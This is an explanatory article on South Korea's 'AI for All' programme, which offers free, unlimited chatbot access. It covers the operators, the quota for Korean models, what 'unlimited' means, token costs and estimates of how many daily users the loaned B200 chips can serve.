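# Can South Korea afford unlimited free AI for everyone? Capacity, cost and quality in the "AI for All" plan

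## What the government promised and how the programme is set up

AI for All (in Korean *Modu-ui AI*, "everyone's AI") is a South Korean government programme to give every resident free, unlimited use of an AI chatbot. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the programme, has chosen three groups of companies to build and operate competing services. SK Telecom and KT, two of the country's three big telecoms companies, each lead one group, and Kakao, the owner of the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. The services must use language models developed by Korean companies for most of their work. The services open to the public on 15 December 2026. The state lends the operators chips in 2026 and plans to contribute to their costs from 2027 to 2030.

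Many Koreans already use AI, mostly from abroad. According to bidding documents cited in The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026), about 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI, and only 1.8 million pay for it. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, told a fiscal strategy meeting on 13 July that everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, and use it without worrying about the cost, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. A week later Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, named a further aim, "AI sovereignty", roughly the ability to rely on Korea's own models. Kim said the state would carry the risk of the early phase and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는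 퇴장*. State support is therefore meant to be temporary, and the operators will eventually need another source of income.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred tokens, and the model also has to read the question and any earlier conversation. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Developers pay for training before the first user arrives, but every question adds to the cost of inference, so a service without usage limits has no built-in cap on its total cost.

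Inference at this scale runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The ministry measures the programme's computing capacity in Nvidia B200s, one type of GPU. The number of people a given number of chips can serve depends on how often those people use the service, so the difference between daily and monthly users matters. If ten million people each open a chatbot once a month, the service has ten million monthly users but only about 330,000 users on an average day.

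The terms "foundation model" and "AI agent" also recur in the government's plans. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build particular services. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps. For example, it could find a benefit, fill in the form and submit it, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to apply.

### From tender to launch

The ministry opened the tender on 13 July 2026 and took applications until 11 August. It sought two or three operators, offered them a combined maximum of 512 B200 GPUs and required them to match this support with their own money. Nam (2026) reported in The Korea Times article *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that bidders also had to estimate how many users and queries to expect. The companies therefore carry much of the forecasting risk, because an operator that guesses too low has to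 find more capacity or let its service slow down.

Six groups applied. The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* lists all three big telecoms companies among the applicants, with the LG companies in Kakao's group. Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's best-known search portal, did not take part. On 28 August the ministry picked the groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Its reviewers had first assessed the written bids, looking at the models, the services and the plans for using the GPUs. They then judged presentations, each with a video of a prototype, on convenience, safety, plans for winning users and what the bidder would contribute to the Korean AI industry.

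A test version was originally due in September, about a month after the selection. An official at an AI company told Nam that this was feasible because the likely bidders were already building chatbots on their own models. But at a kickoff briefing on 4 September, the ministry and the operators spoke of an October test, Han and Shin reported for Edaily, and a closed beta began on 16 October. 유 (2026) reports in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* that the first testers were staff of the participating companies and of public institutions, and that the operators wanted to check stability and user experience. The government planned its own first inspection, behind closed doors, for the same day.

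The launch is still on schedule for December. 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, reported that the ministry confirmed on 2 December that all three services would start together on the 15th. They will share the brand AI for All, with each operator's own service name beside it. On 1 December the beta was still limited to people connected with the services, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. These testers can find faults, but their use is a poor guide to how much or when 52 million residents will use the services, so the operators will probably get their first real measurement of public demand after the launch.

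### The promise

The ministry presented the plan to President Lee Jae Myung at a policy briefing on 16 July. It promised a free, unlimited general chatbot comparable to ChatGPT by December, according to 연 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시, 내년 1인 1 AI에이전트...DC장비 국산화*. The plan also includes a public-service agent that would tell people which state benefits they can claim, such as a youth subsidy, and file the application for them.

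From 2027, the plan is to provide an AI agent for every citizen. The ministry gave the example of a weekend trip. The 2026 chatbot would suggest a two-day itinerary, and the 2027 agent would also make the bookings and pay for them. A ministry official told 연 that the state would support the basic functions so that people could use them easily, but did not promise support for everything an agent might do. The official also said that the agents should later generate enough value to support an ecosystem of their own.

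The service opening on 15 December is mostly the chatbot. In *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, 최 and 윤 (2026) reported in late November that specialised agents would follow from 2027, partly because of worries about the side effects of letting agents act for people. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public body that works with the operators on privacy and safeguards, plans to add agents for booking high-speed trains and for guidance on public benefits in 2027. The July plan promised benefits guidance in 2026, so at least some of the public-service agent seems to have been delayed. Ministries and local governments are preparing 46 public AI services, 31 of them for 2026, and the government will gradually connect such services to AI for All. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the finished version might come at the end of 2027.

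At the same cabinet meeting, President Lee called free provision "not very desirable" and asked for a method that would put no burden on people and yet not be free, according to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. Lee argued that people undervalue what they get for free, and that companies with a fixed operating subsidy have no reason to try hard. One alternative would have users pay and then get the money back, perhaps in local currency, which is vouchers that Korean municipalities issue for use in local shops. Another would give people coupons, so that an operator earns more when more people choose it. Lee also floated a "data dividend", a reward for heavy users whose conversations help to improve the models.

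Bae had just presented free access as the service's main advantage. 김 (2026), in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*, reported that Bae responded to the president's idea by suggesting that the data users share be converted into mileage points. None of this had become policy when the ministry confirmed the launch, and Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* still described access as free. But the president's remarks make it less certain that the services will stay free in the plain sense promised in July. A fixed-value coupon would also cap what the state pays per person, which the July promise did not do.

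### The quota for Korean models

According to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), at least 50% of a service's model use must go to qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% to models from other Korean companies. To qualify, a model must be a foundation model that a Korean company trained independently, not a relabelled foreign one.

Reports differ on what the percentages refer to, and this changes the limit on foreign models. Nam wrote that half of "the AI models used" must be domestic and that 30% of usage must go to other companies' domestic models. Read literally, this would let an operator list two Korean models and two foreign ones, and send up to 70% of its traffic to the foreign models. If both shares refer to usage but the 30% can count towards the 50%, foreign models could take half. The Next Web, working from the bidding documents, reports that domestic models make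 up 50% "of the system" and that other Korean companies cover at least 30% more. Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, also add the two shares, for a minimum of 80% domestic. Han's wording agrees, so the best reading is that foreign models may handle at most 20% of use.

The second share also limits the operators. If "other companies" means companies other than the operator, SK Telecom could give its own model at most 70% of the work, even if the service used no foreign models. The rule therefore guarantees smaller Korean developers some demand.

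The limit on foreign models would be much stricter if the ministry measured use by tokens rather than by requests. Suppose an operator sends 20% of its requests to a foreign model, but chooses hard ones that need five times as many tokens each. For every 100 requests, the foreign model then produces 100 units of text and the Korean models produce 80, so the foreign share is 20% by requests but 56% by tokens. Counting tokens would also make the quality of the Korean models matter more.

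### The operators and their channels

The three groups compete for the same residents, but each starts from a product people already have. The table combines the service names the ministry announced in December with the channels, models and group sizes reported from August to November.

| Operator | Service | Main channels | Models named | Companies in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.dot All (에이닷올) | Phone calls, text messages, app and web | A.X K2 and other Korean models | 20 |
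| KT | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) | App and web, the portal Daum, partner services, Genie TV | KT's own, Upstage, Motif Technologies | 17 |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사) | KakaoTalk; phone through LG Uplus, LG appliances | Kanana, LG's EXAONE | 15 |

SK Telecom aims to reach people who would never install a chatbot by letting them call or text the AI. It also plans to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate, as 최 and 윤 reported. It wants the AI to phone restaurants or institutions that offer no online connection, according to 서 (2026) in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*. KT puts the AI inside its partners' services, so people can use it without leaving the page when they look for a flat on the property site Zigbang or compare prices on Danawa. Kakao has the simplest route, a chat window in an app with about 48 million users, where people are meant to be able to search, apply,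 book and pay.

KT's partners claim more than 60 million points of contact with users, which exceeds the population and so must count many people more than once. These channels still matter for capacity, because a button in KakaoTalk or on a television can reach millions of people on the first day, while a new app has to build up its users gradually.

### The chips for 2026 and the length of the programme

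For 2026, the state gives the operators hardware but no money. Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026) puts the allocation at 512 physical GPUs for the three groups together, based on a ministry project proposal that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon had obtained. MLex's *SK Telecom, Kakao, KT to lead South Korea's project* (2026), a summary of the ministry's official statement of 28 August, gives the same total. 서 gives 512 for each group, which would mean 1,536 chips and is almost certainly a mistake.

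The division of the 512 chips is less well documented. Nam's figure of 256 per operator dates from July, when the ministry might still have chosen only two operators, which would also have made 512. The group that came first in the evaluation receives 256 chips and the other two 128 each, according to the ministry's announcement as reported by 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. Of the two figures, only this split fits both the total and the number of operators. The ministry did not disclose which operator has the double share, because the companies asked it to withhold the ranking. If the three services drew equal numbers of users, two of them would have half as many state chips per user as the third, and would have to make up the difference from their own investment.

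Under the same proposal, the ministry plans to provide 250 billion won a year from 2027 through 2030 and to replace the loan of physical chips with money for renting them. The Next Web also reports that the programme will run through 2030.

### The doubts of July

One day after the policy briefing, Nam raised objections to the plan that have persisted since. Nam asked who would pay for the tokens and whether the operators could stay solvent while giving the service away. Another question was whether there were enough chips for the whole population, given that Nam's own estimate of 18.4 million daily users assumed a medium-sized model and short questions. Nam also asked whether a model light enough to serve everyone could handle difficult requests and public services, and what would happen to the cost when conversations grew longer, heavy users dropped their paid subscriptions for the free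 service, and chatbots turned into agents.

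## What "unlimited" means and how much people might use

Nam's doubts about cost and capacity depend on how much use the services allow and how much people use them. "Unlimited" can mean that nobody pays, that people can send as many messages as they like or, more strictly, that there is no cap on tokens. The distinction between messages and tokens matters because one message can need a hundred times as many tokens as another. "Unlimited" can also mean that the service keeps its speed and its best model at busy times.

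Companies often keep some of these and drop others. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, free ChatGPT users could send it ten messages every five hours. After that, they could continue for free, but only with a smaller, less capable model.

### What officials have promised

At a briefing for bidders on 21 July, officials said the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent should "in principle" be free and have no usage limit, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Operators may add advertising or fees to specialised services and advanced functions. The ministry kept this division when it chose the operators. Because more capable agents use more tokens, it allowed operators to earn money as long as this did not harm the service's public character, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*.

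| Meaning of "unlimited" | What officials have promised | What an operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | Yes, for essential functions | Charge for advanced functions or show advertising in them |
| No cap on messages | Yes, as "no usage limit" on essential functions | Cap the functions it classes as advanced |
| No cap on tokens | Unclear, since "usage" could mean messages or tokens | Shorten answers, restrict file sizes, drop the oldest part of a long chat |
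| No slowdown or weaker model at busy times | No promise reported | Make people wait, or send their questions to a smaller model |

A lot therefore depends on what counts as essential. At the July briefing, the general chatbot was described as being for everyday questions, searching for information and writing documents. An hour of difficult reasoning or the analysis of a 200-page contract could count as essential or not. President Lee had questioned free access the day before the ministry confirmed the launch. As 김 reported it, the confirmation covered the brand, the names and the channels but not the terms of use.

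Switching to a weaker model would be the easiest change to make, and users would be least likely to notice it. The tender allows foreign models only for tasks that Korean models handle badly, such as hard reasoning or work with images and sound. Any operator that uses foreign models therefore needs software to route each question to a model. The operator could use the same software to send more questions to a small model at nine in the evening, and the service would still be free and uncapped.

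The main check on this is that people may leave. A ministry official told bidders that the performance users feel matters more than benchmark scores, and that the ministry might replace an operator with very few users after an annual review. The ministry also plans to assess the operators every quarter and half-year until 2030 and to vary their subsidies with usage and user numbers, according to Financial News' *'AI for All' Government Subsidies to be Differentiatedly Distributed to 3 Companies* (2026). An operator that capped messages would therefore lower the usage figures that help determine its subsidy.

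This gives operators a good reason to leave usage uncapped, but a weaker reason to maintain quality. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, said on 4 September that the government would be able to compare the operators' usage by about March 2027, according to iNews24's transcript of the briefing. Until then, the state's contribution is a fixed number of chips. An operator that runs short of computing capacity in January would probably do better to serve everyone more slowly, or with a lighter model, than to turn people away. If the ministry counts messages rather than tokens, short answers that need little computing will also count as much as long ones.

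### Why one conversation can cost far more than another

Language models do not remember a conversation between turns, so the software sends them the whole of it again with each new message.

Take a chat of 20 turns in which every question has 100 tokens and every answer 500. The model writes 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens. At the first turn it reads only the question, 100 tokens. At the second it reads the first question and answer as well, 700 in all, and each later turn adds another 600. At the twentieth turn it reads 11,500 tokens in order to answer a question of 100. Over the whole chat it reads

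20 × 100 + 600 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 2,000 + 114,000 = 116,000 tokens.

If the user had asked the same 20 questions in separate chats, the model would have written just as much but read only 2,000 tokens. In a single chat, the amount read grows roughly with the square of the chat's length, so a 40-turn chat takes 472,000 tokens of reading, four times as much as a 20-turn chat. A cap on messages would not account for these differences.

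Caching removes most of the repetition. As a model processes a token, it calculates numbers that it will need for all later tokens. If the server keeps these numbers, the model only has to process the new text at each turn. In the example, it then processes each part of the conversation once, which reduces the total from 116,000 tokens to 11,500. If the server also keeps the numbers calculated while the model writes its answers, the model only has to process the 2,000 tokens in the questions.

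The saving has limits. The stored numbers take up GPU memory, which leaves less room for other users, and the model still has to use the whole stored conversation for every token it writes. Servers also delete caches after a while, so if someone asks a question in the morning and returns to the same chat in the evening, the model may have to process the whole conversation again.

Several features of the Korean services will increase the amount of text the model has to process. SK Telecom said in September that its test version would combine the chatbot with search, and KT plans to build on the search service of the portal Daum. If a search adds 3,000 tokens of web pages to a 100-token question, the model has to process 31 times as much text before it answers. 김 reported that KT also plans a memory that, with the user's consent, keeps track of interests, appointments and unfinished tasks,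 and the model has to process whatever the memory supplies. Phone calls tend to consist of many short turns, so SK Telecom's callers could build up long conversations without noticing.

Software developers' requests to AI models now average about 15 input tokens for each output token, compared with about 12 in the 20-turn example. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) analysed requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It found that the average input had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. Many of these requests involve programming, so the figures probably overstate how much input a household chatbot has to process.

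### Hidden reasoning and agents

Nam's estimate of 18.4 million daily users assumed four questions a day and 500 tokens per answer, or 2,000 generated tokens per person per day. Five hundred tokens is reasonable for the text a user sees, but many newer models first write out their reasoning, which the user may never see, and the chips have to generate that text too.

The hidden reasoning can be much longer than the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in May 2025 that the new version of its R1 model used an average of 23,000 tokens per problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, up from 12,000 for the previous version. One such problem takes as many tokens as 46 of the answers in Nam's estimate. Contest mathematics is an extreme case, and a question about bus times needs hardly any reasoning. An operator can switch reasoning off for simple questions or class it as an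 advanced function. How often the services let the model reason at length will probably affect token use more than any plausible error in the estimated number of questions.

Agents also add to the total because, at each step of a task, the model rereads what came before. Anthropic (2025), in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, found that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and that several agents working together used about 15 times as many as chats.

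As a rough example, suppose Nam's average user replaces one of four daily questions with a task for an agent that uses four times the tokens. The daily total rises from 2,000 tokens to 3,500. If a group of agents does the task at 15 times the tokens, the total is 9,000, although the person still makes only four requests a day. The December services are mostly chatbots, so this is mainly a problem for budgets from 2027 on.

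### How many questions people ask

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the paper draws on the company's records of its consumer plans. In July 2025, about 700 million people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages each week, an average of about 26 per person, or 3.7 a day.

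This supports Nam's four questions a day less strongly than it appears to, because the two averages have different bases. The 3.7 messages are averaged over everyone who used ChatGPT at least once in the week, including on days when they did not open it, while Nam's four questions apply to people who use the service on a given day. If half of the weekly users were active on an average day, each active user would have sent about 7.3 messages that day. The figures don't give the actual share, but it must be below 100%, so four is probably too low for a daily user.

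Most requests were fairly light. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only about 4% of messages. This supports the view that most Koreans would make only light use of a free chatbot. The few people who send hundreds of messages also raise the average, so the typical user is likely to send fewer messages than the average suggests.

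However, use tends to grow. ChatGPT's daily messages rose from about 450 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Part of this rise came from new users, but existing users also sent more messages over time. Limits on free accounts held the total down. Most Koreans who use AI are on free versions of foreign services, and the government complains that these limit daily use. Without those limits, some of these people will use AI more.

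The operators expect a moderate start. At the September briefing, each of the three gave a target of about five million monthly users by the end of 2026, and SK Telecom hoped for ten million in 2027. Together, the 2026 targets cover at most 15 million people, well below the 23 million who already use AI. KT said it did not want to recruit users too aggressively but was preparing its system for 20 million.

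The government may also deliberately encourage more use. Besides the data dividend, Lee suggested on 1 December that people who study with AI for All should earn points convertible into local currency, as 김 reported. Rewarding people for completing a course would be safer than rewarding them for each message, which would encourage them to send pointless messages and perhaps to automate them.

### What happened to flat-rate plans

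AI companies have already tried selling heavy use at a fixed price, and several had to back away from it. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because subscribers used it far more than expected. The high price did not prevent losses, and may even have attracted the people who planned to use it most.

The problem was more severe for programming tools. In June 2025 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, replaced the monthly request allowance on its $20 plan with $20 worth of model use. Some customers received unexpected charges, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. It said the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, so the number of requests no longer reflected its costs.

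Anthropic followed in July 2025, announcing that weekly limits for subscribers would begin at the end of August. Some customers had been running its programming agent, Claude Code, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

In June 2025 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, introduced monthly quotas on the stronger models in Copilot, its programming assistant. Paying customers kept unlimited chat with a basic model. In June 2026 GitHub switched to charging by tokens, with a monthly allowance included in each plan.

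These cases are a poor guide to how much the average Korean will use. Their customers were mostly paying programmers and enthusiasts, but AI for All is also meant to reach pensioners who have never used a chatbot. The cases are more useful for showing where problems start. Most customers stayed within reasonable limits, but a small group with automated tools used up the profit margin, and the companies responded with caps, metering or a weaker unlimited model. GitHub's first step is close to what a Korean operator could do under the tender.

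### Whether heavy users would move to the free service

Nam worries that paying users will bring their heavy workloads to AI for All. If the 21 million Koreans on free versions each need Nam's estimate of 2,000 written tokens a day, they need 42 billion a day in total. If the roughly two million who pay each need ten times as much, they need another 40 billion. Demand would then almost double if all the paying users moved to AI for All, and rise by about 10% if a tenth of them did.

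The factor of ten is only an assumption, but paying users seem unlikely to switch to the free services in large numbers at launch. People who pay for ChatGPT or Claude often want the strongest model or a programming agent, and the December services mainly offer a chatbot. But their subscriptions also limit their tokens, as Kim and Han noted, which gives them a reason to try the free services. Many will probably use those for small questions and keep their subscriptions for work.

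Automation is the more serious risk. At the 50 tokens per second that Nam assumed for each user, a program that kept one conversation going all day would produce 4.3 million tokens, as many as 2,160 ordinary users at 2,000 tokens each. Ten thousand such programs would produce 43 billion tokens a day, nearly as many as the 46 billion that all 23 million Korean AI users would need.

An operator can prevent most of this without inconveniencing other users. It can require a login, allow each person one answer at a time and block accounts that are active around the clock. Such rules are technically a cap on tokens. Korean mobile companies have long sold "unlimited" data plans that slow down after a set amount of use, so SK Telecom and KT know how to write this kind of condition. A threshold of 200,000 written tokens a day, for example, would be 100 times Nam's average and would still limit each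 account to a twentieth of what a program running all day could produce.

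## How many people the chips can serve

The two published estimates of how many people one B200 can serve differ by a factor of about 14. Nam's calculation in July comes to 72,000 daily users per chip, while a figure a ministry official gave in September comes to 5,000. The 512 chips on loan from the state could serve about 70% of the population by Nam's estimate, or about 5% by the official's.

### The newspaper's calculation

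Nam started from a speed test published by Nvidia, in which a B200 running Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 handled about 10,000 tokens per second. Nam assumed that each user receives text at 50 tokens per second. At that rate, one chip can serve 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 people at once, and 256 chips can serve 51,200.

The chips can serve more people over a day than at any one moment because each person uses them only briefly. Nam's average user receives 2,000 tokens a day, which take 40 seconds to deliver at 50 tokens per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each of the 51,200 places could serve 86,400 ÷ 40 = 2,160 users if people spread their questions evenly over day and night. Nam assumed that demand at the busiest moment is six times the daily average, which reduces this to 360 users per place, or 18.4 million in total.

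The same calculation can be written as one formula:

daily users = (chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per user per day × peak factor)

With Nam's numbers, this is (256 × 10,000 × 86,400) ÷ (2,000 × 6) = 18.4 million.

The formula does not include the speed of 50 tokens per second because two effects of speed cancel out. At a lower speed, a chip can answer more people at once, but each answer takes longer. Speed still matters indirectly, because a chip produces more tokens in total when each user gets them more slowly.

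Nam's figure of 18.4 million daily users covers only one operator's share of 256 chips. Under the same assumptions, all 512 chips could serve 36.9 million daily users, well above the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI. Nam's assumptions are therefore more favorable to the government's plan than the 18.4 million figure suggests. Nam added that the result also depended on no sudden surge in users.

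### What the benchmark counted

Nvidia took the figure of 10,000 from InferenceMAX, a public benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nam describes the 10,000 as output tokens, which the model writes, but Nvidia wrote only "tokens", and the benchmark almost certainly also counts the tokens the model reads. In another result for Llama 3.3, at 45 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists about 32 simultaneous users and 5,994 tokens per second for each B200. Those users receive only 1,440 tokens per second in total, so most of the 5,994 must be input.

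In the test that Nvidia cited, each request had about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. About half of the 10,000 tokens were output, so a chip could answer about 100 people at once rather than 200. This halves Nam's result to 9.2 million daily users for 256 chips. For 512 chips, the result is 18.4 million, the same as Nam's, because doubling the number of chips offsets halving the number of people each can serve.

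The test conditions also differ from those of a real service. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2025) sends the server random text so that it cannot reuse earlier work through caching. A real chatbot can, so the benchmark understates what the chips can do in long conversations. But it also overstates their capacity by keeping a fixed number of similar requests running all the time, while a real service has quiet minutes and a mixture of very short and very long requests.

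Software also affects how many people a chip can serve. Nvidia reported that software improvements raised the maximum output of a B200 chip running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from about 6,000 tokens per second to 30,000 in two months, at a speed of 100 tokens per second per user. An estimate based on an October 2025 benchmark could therefore be well out of date by December 2026, and probably too low.

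### Long inputs

The amount of input text matters more than any of this. With about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, a B200 handles 6,127 tokens per second at 50 per second for each user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Llama 3.3 70B*. Only about a ninth of these tokens are output, so the chip produces about 680 output tokens per second, enough to answer 14 people at once. With Nam's other assumptions unchanged, one chip serves 4,900 daily users and 512 chips serve 2.5 million.

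A chatbot with web search plausibly reads eight tokens for each token it writes. A question with a search takes 3,100 tokens, and if the operator's standing instructions and the earlier conversation add 900, the model reads 4,000 tokens to write a 500-token answer. It reads much less for a question without search. If half of the answers use search and the other half resemble the shorter test, a chip running Llama writes about 1,200 tokens per second on average, and 512 chips serve about 4.4 million people a day.

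This average is much closer to the lower figure than the upper because questions that involve a search take up nearly all of the chips' time. An operator short of capacity would free more of it by searching less often, or by passing shorter extracts to the model, than by shortening the model's answers.

### Whether very large models cut capacity

Nam also argued that each chip could serve far fewer users because some Korean companies are developing models with more than 500 billion parameters, such as SK Telecom's A.X K1. Its successor, A.X K2, is even larger and is central to the company's AI for All service. But a model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation it needs for each token.

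Llama 3.3 is a dense model, so it uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. A.X K1 and A.X K2 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small part of the model, the router, selects a few experts for each token. In A.X K2, each layer with experts has 256 for the router to choose from. The router selects eight for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

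| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Dense | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| A.X K1 | Mixture of experts | 519 billion | 33 billion |
| A.X K2 | Mixture of experts | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 37 billion |

The figures for the two Korean models come from SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so A.X K2 needs roughly half as much as Llama 3.3, although it is almost ten times as large.

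Memory is a separate limit. The chips have to hold all the experts, because the model may use any of them for the next token. SK Telecom says A.X K2 needs at least 646 GB of memory with its parameters in an 8-bit format, or 370 GB in a 4-bit format. A B200 has about 180 GB, so even the 4-bit version needs at least three chips. Llama 3.3 in 4-bit form takes about 35 GB and fits on one. This minimum hardly matters to an operator with 128 chips or more. On a standard server with eight B200s, the 4-bit A.X K2 would take up 370 GB, and eight separate copies of Llama would take up 280 GB. Either would leave most of the server's memory free for users' conversations.

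The speed of the memory also matters. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that computation is the main limit when a model reads a prompt, because it can process many tokens in parallel. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. One fetch can serve many users if the chips write the next token for all of them at once.

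By a rough calculation, both models can be read from memory fast enough to give a user 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. An eight-chip server can read about 64 terabytes per second from memory, or 8 per chip. Reading all of Llama's 35 GB on one chip therefore takes about 4.4 milliseconds, and reading all of A.X K2's 370 GB on eight chips takes about 5.8. These times stay almost the same however many users share each read. A.X K2 also requires the chips to exchange data for every token, because its experts sit on different chips.

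Mixture-of-experts models need many simultaneous users to be efficient. If 32 users each need eight of 256 experts, chosen at random, about 64% of the experts are in use at every step. The chips then fetch most of the model to serve only 32 people. With several hundred users, they fetch nearly all of it, but much less per user. A popular national chatbot has enough users for this at most hours, but a small operator, or a service in the middle of the night, may not.

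Measurements of a similar model support this. There seems to be no public test of A.X K2 under the benchmark's conditions, but DeepSeek R1 is a good substitute because it also has 61 layers, 256 experts of which eight are used per token, one shared expert and the same method of compressing the stored conversation. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports 10,853 tokens per second per B200 when each user receives 45 tokens per second, and 9,185 when each receives 60, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A model of 671 billion parameters can therefore roughly match the 10,000 that Nvidia reported for Llama.

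The comparison somewhat favours the larger model, because the DeepSeek test dates from May 2026 and used newer software than Nvidia's. It also used several linked servers, with separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, and a technique that lets the model predict several tokens at once. One of the measured set-ups had 44 chips, so an operator with 128 could run two and part of a third. With the longer inputs, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* gives 4,610 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second, 25% less than for Llama. These DeepSeek results are also newer than the Llama ones, so the gap may be wider when both models run on equally recent software.

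SK Telecom's own tests show more directly how much extra size slows a model, because A.X K1 and A.X K2 have the same number of active parameters. The company ran both in 8-bit form on one server with eight B200 chips and 32 simultaneous users. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the larger A.X K2 was 18% slower, which SK Telecom attributes to its size. With 120,000 tokens it was 35% faster, because A.X K2 looks back at only 2,048 selected tokens of the earlier text, however long that text is. Thirty-two users are far too few to show how many people a busy chatbot could serve on these chips, but the tests suggest that other design choices can outweigh a large increase in total parameters.

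Nam's warning holds better in two other situations. The first is when users want text faster. Running DeepSeek R1 with short inputs, a B200 produces 9,185 tokens per second in total when each user receives 60 per second, but 3,047 when each receives 100 and 941 when each receives 125, because the links between servers can no longer keep up. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before its answer, the user waits 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second but only 16 seconds at 125. Reasoning could therefore reduce capacity both by adding tokens and by requiring higher speeds to keep the wait bearable.

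The second factor is the number format. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison* finds that the 4-bit version produces 279% more tokens per chip than the 8-bit version at the same speed per user. SK Telecom released A.X K2 in 8-bit form but also tested a 4-bit version, which kept 99% of the average score on eleven tests. With long inputs, the company measured a speed gain of about 65%. An operator that stays with 8 bits to preserve quality loses much of its potential capacity.

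Very long documents slow down even the 4-bit version. With 120,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, about the length of a novel and a two-page summary, the eight-chip server processed 20,300 tokens per second. Only one in 121 of these was output, so the 32 users shared about 168 output tokens per second, or about five each. The short-question estimates don't apply if people routinely upload documents this long. Caching helps when the same person asks a second question about the same document.

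### Peaks and reserves

A peak factor of six is a cautious assumption for an ordinary day. If demand stayed at six times the average for a whole hour, that hour would account for a quarter of the day's use. If the busiest hour accounted for 10% of the day's use, the factor would be 2.4. South Korea has one time zone, so its evening peak will be sharper than a worldwide service's, but three would still be a reasonable planning figure. Using three instead of six would double every estimate of daily users in this section.

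The figure could exceed six on an exceptional day. A deadline for a state benefit or a big news event may bring millions of people to the service within minutes, and the KakaoTalk channel makes it very easy to reach.

Operators can handle some of this by slowing each user's responses. In the test with long inputs, a B200 running DeepSeek R1 handles 6,799 tokens per second if each user gets 30 per second, 47% more than if each gets 50. Thirty tokens per second is still faster than most people read, and the slowdown would be less noticeable than a queue. On SK Telecom's phone service, the delay before the first word matters more than the speed afterwards, because callers notice silence.

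Nam's formula also assumes that all the chips run the chatbot all the time. In practice, some will be out of service, and operators need others to test new versions. Speech recognition, speech output and safety filters also need computing capacity, although some of this can run on cheaper hardware. The quota for Korean models takes up more capacity, because an operator that has to send at least 30% of its use to other companies' models must keep several models loaded, each with its own reserve for busy moments. If all this takes up 20% of an operator's chips, the operator can serve 20% fewer people.

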